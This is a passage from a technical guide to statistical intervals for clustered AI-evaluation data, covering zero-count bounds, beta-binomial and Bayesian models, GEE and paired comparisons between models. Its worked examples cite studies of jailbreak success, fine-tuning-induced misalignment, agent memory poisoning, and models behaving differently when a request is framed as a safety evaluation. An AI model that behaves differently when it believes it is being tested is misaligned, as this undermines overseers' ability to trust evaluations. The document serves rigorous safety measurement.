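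A similar argument applies to the count of flagged prompts in the Claude 2 model card. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, a prompt's chance of being flagged is at least as high as its rate of harmful responses. The upper limit of 3.09% for flagged prompts is then also an upper limit for the rate of harmful responses, but the lower limit applies only to flagged prompts.

### No occurrences in 1,000 completions

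If the misbehavior had never appeared in the invented study, the clustered standard error would be zero, and both the t interval and the cluster bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%. The design effect would be zero divided by zero, so there would be no value to put into the Wilson or Korn-Graubard formula.

It is still possible to calculate an upper bound by asking how high the true rate could be before a result of zero became unlikely. For one randomly drawn prompt with rate $p_i$, the chance of no occurrences in 50 completions is $(1-p_i)^{50}$. Averaged over the population of prompts, this chance has limits on both sides:

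$$(1-p)^{50} \;\le\; E\left[(1-p_i)^{50}\right] \;\le\; 1-p.$$

The right-hand limit holds because raising a number between 0 and 1 to the 50th power can't make it larger. The left-hand limit is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The 20 prompts are independent, so raising everything to the 20th power gives limits for the whole study:

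$$(1-p)^{1000} \;\le\; P(\text{no occurrences}) \;\le\; (1-p)^{20}.$$

A one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a zero result falls to 5%. Setting the left-hand expression to 0.05 gives $1-0.05^{1/1000}$, or 0.30%. This is the bound if all prompts share one rate. The right-hand expression gives $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%, which holds however much the prompts differ. (The "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of independent trials, gives nearly the same answers, 0.3% and 15%.)

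The two bounds differ by a factor of 46, and we can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth, because the ICC can't be estimated when every observation is zero. The evaluator can narrow the range only by assuming something about the prompts that would elicit the behavior. The table is based on the assumption that some share of prompts elicits it at the stated rate and the rest never do.

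| Rate on the prompts that elicit the behavior | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0.44% |
| The same low rate on every prompt | 0.30% |

If a jailbreak works half of the time on the prompts where it works at all, the upper bound would be 7%. A beta-binomial model replaces the two groups of prompts with a continuous distribution of rates.

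All of these bounds are for a population of prompts. For the average rate on only the 20 tested prompts, the 0.30% bound always holds, because the chance of no occurrences is the product of the 20 values of $(1-p_i)^{50}$. For a given average rate, this product is largest when all the rates are equal.

Before any fine-tuning, the model in Nadaf gave no misaligned answers in 400 tries on the eight standard questions. The upper bound for those eight questions is 0.75%. If we could treat the eight as a random sample, the upper bound for questions in general would be between 0.75% and 31.2%. In the experiment that blocked misalignment during training, the model gave no misaligned answers on any of the 83 prompts, which lowers the worst-case bound to 3.5%.

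*Who Gets Named* also reports a zero count on one measure, with no named individuals in 600 answers to Polish prompts. It gives the Clopper-Pearson bound and the rule of three because GEE and ordinary logistic regression both failed for this measure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% if the 600 answers are independent. But they came from only 30 prompts, with 20 answers each, and the worst-case bound for 30 prompts is 9.5%.

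Sometimes it is correct to assume the worst case, in which each cluster counts as only one observation. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory. In one condition, no observable read of the planted entry occurred in 141 eligible trials. Those trials came from nine configurations, and the outcome was deterministic within each configuration, so repeating a trial added no information. The paper therefore reports a Wilson upper limit for 0 of 9, which is 29.9%. Treating all 141 trials as independent would have given about 2.7%.

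When no events are observed, the effective sample size is undefined, so the NCHS rules use the actual sample size, which is the optimistic end of the range, and require a statistician to review the estimate. Without that review, the rule would be risky for AI evaluations. In the earlier example where one prompt in ten always produces the misbehavior, 12% of 20-prompt studies contain no bad prompt. With 1,000 as the sample size, their intervals would end near 0.4%, far below the true rate of 10%. The next table gives the resulting coverage over all studies, calculated from the binomial distribution.

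| Interval (95%) | Coverage with 1,000 as the size after a zero | Coverage with 20 as the size after a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson on the effective sample size | 83.5% | 95.7% |
| Korn-Graubard | 86.7% | 98.9% |

To show that a rate is below 1% however much prompts differ, an evaluator needs 299 prompts with no occurrences of the behavior. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur derives the same figures for independent trials. Sampling each prompt 50 times instead of once does not reduce these numbers, because in the worst case a prompt that doesn't produce the behavior the first time never will.

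### Misbehavior on a single prompt

Suppose the misbehavior appears on only one of the 20 prompts, in 40 of its 50 completions. The estimated rate is 4%. The clustered standard error always equals the estimate when only one prompt shows the behavior and all prompts have the same number of completions, so here it is 4 percentage points. The t interval then includes zero, even though the evaluator has seen the misbehavior 40 times.

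The cluster bootstrap does the same for a different reason: the 36% of resamples that miss the bad prompt all have a rate of zero.

| Interval for one bad prompt in 20 (95%) | Limits |
|---|---|
| t interval | −4.4 to 12.4% |
| Percentile cluster bootstrap | 0 to 12% |
| Wilson on the effective sample size of 24 | 0.7 to 20.0% |
| Korn-Graubard | 0.1 to 22.6% |
| Logit with a t value | 0.5 to 26.9% |
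| Wilson on the number of prompts | 0.6 to 22.2% |

The intervals in the last four rows exclude zero, as they should, and their upper limits are about twice those of the t interval and the bootstrap.

These repairs fail if the bad prompt produced the misbehavior only once. The estimate and its standard error would both be 0.1%, the effective sample size would be 999, and the Wilson interval would run from 0.02% to 0.56%, as if the completions were independent. The estimated design effect is 1 whatever the true ICC, because clustering can't be detected from a single occurrence.

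For such results, the evaluator can count prompts instead of completions. A prompt's rate can't be higher than its chance of showing the behavior at least once, so an upper limit for the share of prompts that show the behavior is also an upper limit for the behavior rate. If one prompt in 20 shows it, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 24.9%, whether the behavior appeared once or 40 times for that prompt. The method is of little use when many prompts show the behavior. With eight of 20, as in the original invented data, the limit is 64%.

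## Do models of how prompts differ give better intervals?

The adjusted Wilson and Korn-Graubard intervals account for how much the behavior's rate varies between prompts but not for the shape of that distribution, and they fail if the behavior appears once or never. A statistical model that assumes a shape gives an interval for any data, even a zero count, but the interval's accuracy depends on how close the assumed shape is to the real one.

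### The beta-binomial model

The most common model for counts of this kind is the beta-binomial. Each prompt's rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Given that rate, the number of occurrences in $m$ completions is binomial:

$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad X_i \mid p_i \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(m, p_i).$$

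The mean of the beta distribution is $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is the behavior rate for the population of prompts. Its variance is $p(1-p)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. Since the ICC is the variance between prompts divided by $p(1-p)$,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

If $\alpha+\beta$ is large, all prompts have nearly the same rate. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both below 1, most prompts have rates near 0 or 1.

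Averaging the binomial probability over the beta distribution gives the probability of $x$ occurrences on one prompt,

$$P(X_i = x) = \binom{m}{x}\frac{B(x+\alpha,\; m-x+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all prompts gives the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that make it largest. For the invented data they are about 0.118 for $\alpha$ and 0.978 for $\beta$. The ICC is then 0.48, close to the earlier estimate of 0.47. The fitted model predicts that 59% of prompts will show no misbehavior in 50 completions, and in the data 12 of 20 show none.

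The fitted mean is 10.8%, though, not 12%. The fitted beta distribution gives about 14% of prompts a rate above 30%, while four of the 20 invented prompts (20%) have a rate of 30% or more. The plain average of the prompt rates is unbiased whatever the true distribution is, but the model's mean can be biased if that distribution isn't a beta.

To get an interval from the likelihood, the evaluator takes each candidate mean and finds the ICC that best fits the data given that mean. The candidate stays in the 95% interval if the resulting log-likelihood is no more than 1.92 below its overall maximum (1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). For the invented data, the interval runs from 4.4% to 23.5%.

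A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown parameters before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. The range that holds the central 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Bowyer and colleagues compute one for clustered data with a few lines of Python. They write the model in terms of the overall rate $\theta$ and the sum $d=\alpha+\beta$:

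1. Draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the beta-binomial likelihood of the observed counts.
3. Redraw values of $\theta$ with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn values.

The calculation takes no more than a fifth of a second. With their priors, the credible interval for the invented data is about 5.5 to 25.5%. The Wilson interval on the effective sample size is 5.2 to 25.4%, so the model makes very little difference for a data set like this one.

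### The experiment behind the Bayesian recommendation

Bowyer and colleagues tested this method against others on simulated benchmarks with clustered questions. For each simulated benchmark, they drew the overall accuracy and the concentration of the clusters at random, then a rate for each cluster, then the answers:

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,1), \quad d \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(1,1), \quad \theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)), \quad y_{i,t}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

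$\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ is the uniform distribution, so every overall accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The researchers used data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. For each size, they drew 100 values of $\theta$ and generated 200 data sets per value. On every data set they computed normal, percentile bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without allowing for the clusters. They also computed the ordinary Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters.

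Only the Bayesian interval with the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller recommends the normal interval with clustered standard errors, but its coverage was too low in the smaller data sets. The paper says its authors know of no "readily available frequentist methods" for this kind of clustered data.

### Would the result hold for other data?

The simulation drew $\theta$ and $d$ from the same priors that the Bayesian method used. When the priors match, a 95% credible interval must contain the true rate in 95% of data sets on average. The Bayesian interval's success therefore confirms that the code works, but it is little evidence of how well the interval would do on data from other sources.

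The prior for $d$ is also a strong assumption about the ICC. Under $\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1)$, the ICC, $1/(d+1)$, averages 0.6 and has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. ICCs of 0.6 occur in evaluations, but *Who Gets Named* measured 0.258, and the prior gives only a 6% chance of a value that low or lower.

The competing clustered interval could have been better, because it used the normal multiplier, 1.96, and a standard error with no correction for few clusters. With five clusters, these two choices alone would lower the coverage from 95% to about 85%, even if the cluster rates were normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues try t intervals in an appendix, but only for comparing two models on independent questions. They found that these had better coverage than normal intervals, but dismissed them because they were more than 100 percentage points wide at small sample sizes.

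Survey statisticians had long since published frequentist intervals for clustered proportions, such as Korn and Graubard's, but the experiment left them out. One interval of this kind had close to 95% coverage when Anglin simulated 20 clusters. The beta-binomial model's likelihood interval is also frequentist, although its 1.92 cutoff is an approximation for large samples.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with data that did not match the priors. For clustered questions, they drew $\theta$ from three narrower distributions, centered on 17%, 50% and 83%, and then fixed it at 50%, 80% and 95%. The clustered Bayesian interval stayed close to its nominal coverage in all these tests, while the other methods' coverage tended to be too low in small data sets. Because the model treats successes and failures alike, the result at 95% accuracy also applies to a behavior rate of 5%.

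This is useful evidence that the uniform prior for the overall rate does little harm. But the tests with a fixed $\theta$ still drew $d$ from $\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1)$, and the paper reports no test in which the ICC or the beta shape was wrong. The appendix's other mismatch tests cover independent questions and comparisons of two models, not the clustered interval.

A test on real data gave weaker results. Zhang and Martinez collected ten judgments per item from AI graders, used beta-binomial distributions to estimate how often each grader accepts a wrong answer, and checked the intervals against human labels. With an ordinary binomial model, the nominal 95% intervals for this rate contained the human-based value in none of 42 settings. On the half of the study with balanced data, the beta-binomial model raised the coverage for this rate and for the share of correct answers to 90%, which means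 the intervals still missed twice as often as they should.

### How much the prior matters

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a UK AISI paper on Bayesian models for evaluations, uses a parameter that plays the same role as $d$ but gives it a prior with a mean of 10 instead of 1. If nothing else distinguishes the prompts, this prior implies an average ICC of 0.2. The table gives approximate figures for the beta-binomial model with each prior for $d$ and a uniform prior for the overall rate.

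| Data | Prior with average ICC 0.6 | Prior with average ICC 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data, 95% interval | 5.5 to 25.5% | 5 to 23.5% |
| No occurrences in 1,000, one-sided 95% upper limit | 7.8% | 4.8% |

In the invented data, eight prompts have very different rates. This is clear evidence of a high ICC, so the prior has little influence. When the behavior never occurs, the upper limit can fall anywhere from 0.30% to 13.9% without a model, and where it falls with one depends on the prior. For example, an evaluator certain that the ICC is 0.1 would get an upper limit of about 0.9%.

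The wrong prior can therefore make the interval too narrow, which is the error that clustering was meant to fix. Suppose again that one prompt in ten always produces the misbehavior and the rest never do. In 12% of studies with 20 prompts, none of the prompts will produce it. With the second prior, the two-sided 95% interval for such a study ends at about 6.7%, below the true rate of 10%, so its coverage can't exceed 88%. With the first prior, it ends almost exactly at 10%. For a zero count, an evaluator should report the upper limit under several priors, because a single credible interval doesn't show how much the limit depends on the prior.

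### Mixed models and the typical prompt

A logistic mixed model also gives every prompt its own rate, but it works on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,\tau^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the log-odds for the median prompt, and $\tau$ measures how much prompts differ. The model's main attraction is its flexibility to include terms for the type of request, the system prompt or the language, and several random effects, such as one for templates and another for prompts within templates. The beta-binomial model cannot represent several levels of clustering as conveniently.

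The danger is in converting the result back to a rate. Suppose the fitted model has $\mu=-3$ and $\tau=2$. The rate for the typical prompt is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 4.7%. But the behavior rate is the average over all prompts,

$$E[p_i] = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu+\tau z)}}\,\phi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and this comes to 13.0%. The two differ because rates can't go below zero. A prompt two log-odds units below the middle has a rate of 0.7%, only four points lower than the typical prompt, while a prompt two units above it has a rate of 27%, which is 22 points higher.

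Converting the ends of the interval for $\mu$ to rates doesn't give a valid interval for the average rate. If the interval for $\mu$ runs from −4 to −2, the ends convert to 1.8% and 11.9%, which excludes the average rate of 13%. An evaluator who reported this as an interval for the behavior rate would understate the risk. A correct interval comes from calculating the average rate for each plausible combination of $\mu$ and $\tau$. Bayesian software makes this easy because it produces thousands of such combinations. The interval then widens to reflect uncertainty about $\tau$.

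Estimating the typical prompt's rate is legitimate, but an evaluator of dangerous behavior usually wants to know something else. For example, the median rate of the 20 invented prompts is zero.

### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) model the average rate directly, without assuming a distribution for the prompts' rates. The evaluator specifies a model for the average and guesses the correlation between completions of the same prompt, usually by assuming it is the same for every pair. This "working" correlation determines how much weight each prompt gets. The standard error comes from the clustered variance formula, which Liang and Zeger developed for this method, so it remains valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong.

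If all prompts have the same number of completions, GEE gives the same estimate and standard error for a single rate as the unadjusted clustered method. For the invented data, these are 12% and 5.0 points. Most software computes the interval on the log-odds scale, which gives 5.1% to 25.6%.

With unequal numbers, the weight of a prompt with $m_i$ completions is proportional to

$$\frac{m_i}{1+(m_i-1)\rho}.$$

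In the earlier example of four prompts with 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions, a working correlation of 0.47 gives the largest prompt 27% of the weight, instead of the 70% it has in the pooled rate. The estimate is 23.4%, close to the simple average over prompts of 22.5% and far from the pooled rate of 45%. This weighting is sensible if the number of completions is unrelated to the prompt's rate. Otherwise, it estimates neither the average over prompts nor the average over completions.

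Like other methods based on clustered standard errors, GEE struggles with few prompts and with a behavior that never occurred.

### HiBayES

UK AISI's HiBayES combines these ideas in a Python package for evaluation logs from Inspect. Its models are logistic or beta-binomial, with as many levels as the data have, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and areas within models. The package uses NumPyro to sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through possible parameter values and samples the more plausible ones more often. The paper recommends running four chains of 2,000 to 4,000 samples each, after 2,000 warm-up steps, and using several checks that the chains agree.

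Such models estimate each group's rate from both its own data and the other groups' data, which statisticians call partial pooling. The fewer observations a group has, the more its estimate moves towards those of the other groups. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. Other developers are more cautious about small samples. Arawjo's evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

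In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The Bayesian model estimates 47% accuracy on coding, with a 95% interval of 44 to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval of 83 to 85%. The ordinary 95% normal intervals would be practically the same, at 44 to 50% and 83 to 85%. The paper calls the usual standard errors misleading and says they are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but it compares bars of one standard error with 95% intervals.

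The difference in the overall estimate is more meaningful. Pooling all the answers gives an accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall accuracy halfway between the accuracies of the two areas, with an interval wide enough to span both. It treats the two areas as a sample from a wider population of areas, just as clustered intervals treat the prompts as a sample from a wider population of prompts.

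However, two areas provide little information about such a population. A t interval based on two clusters would extend far below 0% and far above 100%. The Bayesian interval is narrower because its prior assumes that areas vary with a standard deviation of around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The two observed areas differ by about 1.8 on that scale, far more than the prior makes plausible. An evaluator with so few groups should rerun the model with a wider prior and see whether the interval changes.

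*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison, also favors these models. Its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data under a hierarchical Bayesian model as under the cluster bootstrap. This stability is valuable when each attempt is expensive. But a prior makes estimates more stable whether or not it is correct, so the result does not show that the intervals have the right coverage.

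HiBayES is unfinished, and its *Getting Started* warns that functions will change and users should expect bugs. The documentation recommends HiBayES for people who have already explored their data and the candidate models. Exploring both first is good advice for any of the methods in this section.

### When rates pile up at 0 and 1

In many evaluations, the model behaves the same way every time on some prompts or tasks. Luettgau and colleagues found this on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They ran four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten repeats per task and 11,650 attempts in total. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed.

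A binomial model that gives all tasks of the same difficulty one success rate can't reproduce this pattern. If the rate were 50%, almost every task would have between two and eight successes in ten attempts. A beta-binomial model can reproduce it, because a beta distribution with both parameters below 1 has peaks at both ends. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* post reports that the beta-binomial model fitted the GAIA data better, according to WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data.

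A normal distribution of log-odds handles such data less well. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds, so the model can only approach these rates when $\tau$ is very large. The typical prompt's rate then becomes almost meaningless, and the estimated average depends heavily on the tails of the normal distribution.

The beta distribution treats harmless and dangerous prompts as parts of one smooth distribution, so it can't represent a group of prompts whose rate is exactly zero. If an evaluator believes that a filter blocks some requests completely, a mixture model is more realistic. One parameter gives the share of prompts that the filter blocks, and a beta distribution describes the rest. But with 50 completions per prompt, a rate of zero and a rate of 0.1% look almost identical, so the data are rarely enough to determine which model is right.

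An ICC near 1 makes some quantities hard to estimate, but not a plain behavior rate. Zhang and Martinez prove that if a grader always repeats its first verdict on an item, its error rates can't be estimated without human labels, however many judgments the evaluator collects. The overall share of positive verdicts can still be estimated. Each item then gives only one yes-or-no observation, so an ordinary Wilson interval with the number of prompts as the sample size is enough for a behavior rate.

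## How should two models or two conditions be compared?

Evaluators often compare how much two models misbehave, or how one model behaves with and without a new instruction. Separate intervals around the two rates are a poor guide to the difference between them, because the difficulty of the prompts affects both rates.

Suppose the 1,000 invented completions came from model A, and the evaluator samples 50 completions from model B for each of the same 20 prompts. The table shows how many times the behavior occurred on each prompt.

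| | 12 harmless prompts | The other eight prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 each | 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 120 (12.0%) |
| Model B | 0 each | 0, 1, 2, 4, 10, 15, 25, 35 | 92 (9.2%) |
| Difference | 0 each | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 28 (2.8 points) |

### Taking differences within prompts

When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract first and compute the standard error afterwards. Let $d_i = \hat p_{iA}-\hat p_{iB}$ be the difference between the two observed rates on prompt $i$, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these differences. If each prompt is its own cluster, the paired standard error is

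$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

This is the same calculation as the clustered standard error of a single rate, with each prompt's difference between the models in place of its rate. The evaluator doesn't need to match individual completions from models A and B, because the calculation uses only each prompt's totals.

The next table compares this method with two that ignore the pairing. The naive test treats all 2,000 completions as independent. The unpaired clustered method computes a clustered standard error for each model (5.1 and 4.3 points) and combines the two as $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$.

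| Method | Standard error (points) | Difference divided by standard error | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 5.5 |
| Clustered, unpaired | 6.7 | 0.4 | −10.8 to 16.4 |
| Clustered, paired | 0.93 | 3.0 | 0.8 to 4.8 |

If the prompts themselves come in groups, the differences have to be added up within each group before squaring. With $C$ groups, the formula becomes

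$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}\cdot\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big]^2}.$$

Miller gives the same formula without the factor $C/(C-1)$. How the prompts are grouped can change the conclusion. If the 20 prompts are four versions of each of the five requests described earlier, the average differences per request are 6, 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 points. The standard error rises to 1.3 points and the ratio falls to 2.2. With five clusters the critical value is 2.78, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 6.4 points and now includes zero.

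### Why clustering widens one interval and narrows the other

Both effects come from the variation between prompts. If prompt $i$ has true rates $p_{iA}$ and $p_{iB}$, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_{bA}^2+\sigma_{bB}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_{iA},p_{iB})}{G}+\frac{\sigma_{wA}^2+\sigma_{wB}^2}{Gm}.$$

The unpaired clustered method leaves out the covariance, so its interval for the difference allows for the possibility that model A got the dangerous prompts and model B the harmless ones, which can't happen when both get the same set. The naive method also leaves out the covariance, but it divides the between-prompt variances by $Gm$ instead of $G$. Its intervals are therefore too narrow for each rate and, in this example, too wide for the difference.

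The observed rates of the two models have a correlation of 0.995 across the invented prompts, so almost all the variation between prompts cancels in the differences between the models. Most of the remaining variation is noise from sampling 50 completions. That noise alone would give a standard error of 1.03 points, slightly above the estimated 0.93, so the invented differences vary slightly less than real ones usually would. Using 1.03 would lower the ratio from 3.0 to 2.7.

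Extra completions therefore help much more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate. With 500 completions per prompt, the noise in the paired comparison would fall to about 0.3 points, while the standard error of model A's own rate would stay at 5.1 points.

The gain from pairing depends on the two models misbehaving often on the same prompts. Suppose model B had misbehaved 35 times on the prompt where model A did so once, and never on the prompt where model A did so 40 times. Both overall rates would be unchanged, but the paired standard error would be 5.4 points and the ratio would be 0.5.

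If both models' rates vary equally across prompts and have correlation $r$, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by $1-r$. A correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the gain in 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four benchmarks. The sample-size formula for unpaired data gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired data.

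Kotawala also warns against planning such studies by taking the number of questions that many power calculators give for each of two independent groups and multiplying it by $1-r$. To detect a difference between 65% and 60% accuracy with 80% power and a correlation of 0.3, three of the five tools and formulas he tried give 515 questions this way, but the correct number is 1,028. The shortcut counts the variance of only one model, although a difference contains the variance of both.

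### Flipping signs prompt by prompt

A sign-flip test doesn't require a standard error. If the two models behaved identically on every prompt, their labels would be arbitrary, and swapping the labels on a prompt would only change the sign of the difference between the models on that prompt. The evaluator goes through every combination of signs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large in absolute value as the observed one.

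The 12 harmless prompts have a difference of zero, so flipping the sign doesn't change them. The other eight allow $2^8 = 256$ combinations of signs. All eight differences favor model B, so only the observed signs and their complete reversal give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008. The paired t test gives 0.007.

The wild cluster bootstrap for a single rate also flips signs, but it assumes a symmetry that is unlikely for rare misbehavior. In a comparison, the symmetry holds if the models are identical, but not necessarily if they are only equal on average. If two models had the same average rate, but model B was slightly safer on most prompts and far worse on a rare kind, most sets of prompts would contain none of that kind, and the test would often favor model B.

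The minimum of six clusters applies here too, but only clusters that show a difference count towards it. If the invented prompts come from five requests, only three of those requests show a difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

The p-value from a sign-flip test also depends on which units are flipped. Nadaf tested whether limiting the weight directions that fine-tuning could change would reduce a measure of broad misalignment. Flipping signs separately for each test item gave a one-sided p-value of 0.033. When items that shared a prompt were flipped together, the p-value rose to 0.052, even though the estimated effect was larger.

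Pairing does not always help. In *Who Gets Named*, comparing nine questions in English and in translation gave a p-value of 0.074 after a design-effect correction that ignored the pairing. A sign-flip test over the nine pairs gives 0.095, even though the average difference was large, at 21 points, and the test can give p-values as low as 0.004 with nine pairs. Pairing probably helped little because a question's naming rate in English was a poor guide to its rate in translation.

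The same study's comparisons between models benefit more. All four models answered all 120 prompts, and according to the study, the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction here. GPT-5.6 Sol named an individual in 21.8% of answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. A test that ignores prompts gives a p-value of $2.6\times10^{-9}$, and one that compares the models within each prompt gives $7.2\times10^{-12}$. The second test still treats answers to the same prompt as separate evidence, so it shows only that the models differ on these prompts. A claim about the size of the gap on other prompts needs the paired clustered standard error.

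### Different prompts and overlapping intervals

If each model gets its own prompts, the covariance is zero and the unpaired clustered standard error is correct. For rates like those in the invented example, it is 6.7 percentage points with 20 prompts per model. Reducing it to the paired value of 0.93 points would take about 1,030 prompts per model, with 50 completions per prompt.

The same loss occurs when an evaluator tests two conditions on separate prompts, such as one set of requests with a safety instruction and another without it. Running every request under both conditions avoids this. If two developers have already published scores on different questions, only the unpaired comparison is possible. If they used the same questions, Miller suggests publishing the correlation between the models' scores along with the standard errors, because a reader can then calculate

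$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B.$$

For grouped prompts, $r$ has to be the correlation between the groups' totals.

Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference, even with independent estimates, but readers without that number often do it. If both estimates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Requiring separation is therefore equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006. The naive Wilson intervals for the invented models, 10.1 to 14.2% and 7.6 to 11.2%, overlap even though the naive test rejects equality.

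Checking whether the two intervals overlap works much worse when both models answer the same prompts. The clustered t intervals run from 1.3 to 22.7% for model A and from 0.2 to 18.2% for model B. They overlap almost completely, yet model B did at least as well on every prompt. The intervals are wide because the average difficulty of the 20 prompts is uncertain, and both models share that uncertainty.

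### Two p-values from 20 items

Pairing removes the effect of shared prompt difficulty from the comparison, but it doesn't make up for having few prompts. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models respond differently when a request is described as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 items and presented each paraphrase as part of an evaluation, as a live user's message and as a neutral request. With seven generations for each combination, every model produced 840 responses from the 20 items.

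One comparison uses OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The aim was to estimate how much that training changed the effect of the evaluation wording, relative to the neutral wording, on harmful responses. A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item gave a coefficient of −0.99 for this change, with a standard error of 0.44. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives −2.25, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.025 under the normal approximation.

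They then ran a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of the items and calculated the bootstrap-t ratio in each (the change in the coefficient divided by the new standard error). The p-value is the share of resamples in which this ratio was at least 2.25 in absolute value, which was 0.18.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the gap to a known weakness of the method with rare events. They say a small fraction of resamples contain hardly any harmful responses, and unstable standard errors in those resamples inflate the ratio. They also note that the coefficient was negative in 99.5% of resamples. They therefore keep 0.025 as their main result.

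This explanation is at best incomplete. A p-value of 0.18 means that about 18% of resamples exceeded the observed ratio, which is not a small fraction. The evidence cited for instability is that the resampled standard errors have an upper quartile of 0.73, against a median of 0.42. But a large standard error makes the ratio smaller, so only unusually small standard errors, or coefficients far from the original, could inflate it.

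The 99.5% agreement on sign adds little to the original test, because a coefficient normally distributed around −0.99 with a standard error of 0.44 would be negative 98.8% of the time.

A more likely cause is that the result depends on very few items. After assistant training, the model gave 48 harmful responses, 29 of them to one item. That item is missing from 36% of resamples, and a new set of 20 items could also lack anything like it. For refusals, which are common and occur on more items, the two methods give similar results (0.050 and 0.062).

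The bootstrap p-value may also be wrong, because 26 resamples failed and logistic regression behaves badly when events are sparse. But the normal approximation is the weaker choice for the main result. Replacing it with a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom raises the p-value to just under 0.04. In simulations of a method that economists use to compare changes between groups, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that the usual tests rejected true null hypotheses much too often when there were few clusters, and that leaving out one cluster at a time gave much better results. Leaving out each of the 20 items in turn would also show how much the coefficient depends on the item with 29 harmful responses.

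The p-value for a simpler comparison from the same study depends just as much on the method. The assistant version gave harmful responses 3.6% of the time under the evaluation wording and 7.1% under the live-user wording. Six items had fewer harmful responses under the evaluation wording, none had more, and 14 were tied. Burnat and Davidson report a p-value of 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences. With six untied items, however, the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Their clustered logistic regression gives 0.175. They describe the study as a pilot and plan a version with 480 items, which is reasonable because the current evidence is weak.

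### A tiny correlation in very large clusters

Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. For each pair, he took the difference between the two models' scores on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) of those differences within subjects.

The median ICC is 0.0010. With 859 questions in a cluster, even that gives a design effect of 1.88, which makes the standard error 37% larger. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC is 0.036 and the design effect is 31.5, because much of the gap between them comes from particular subjects.

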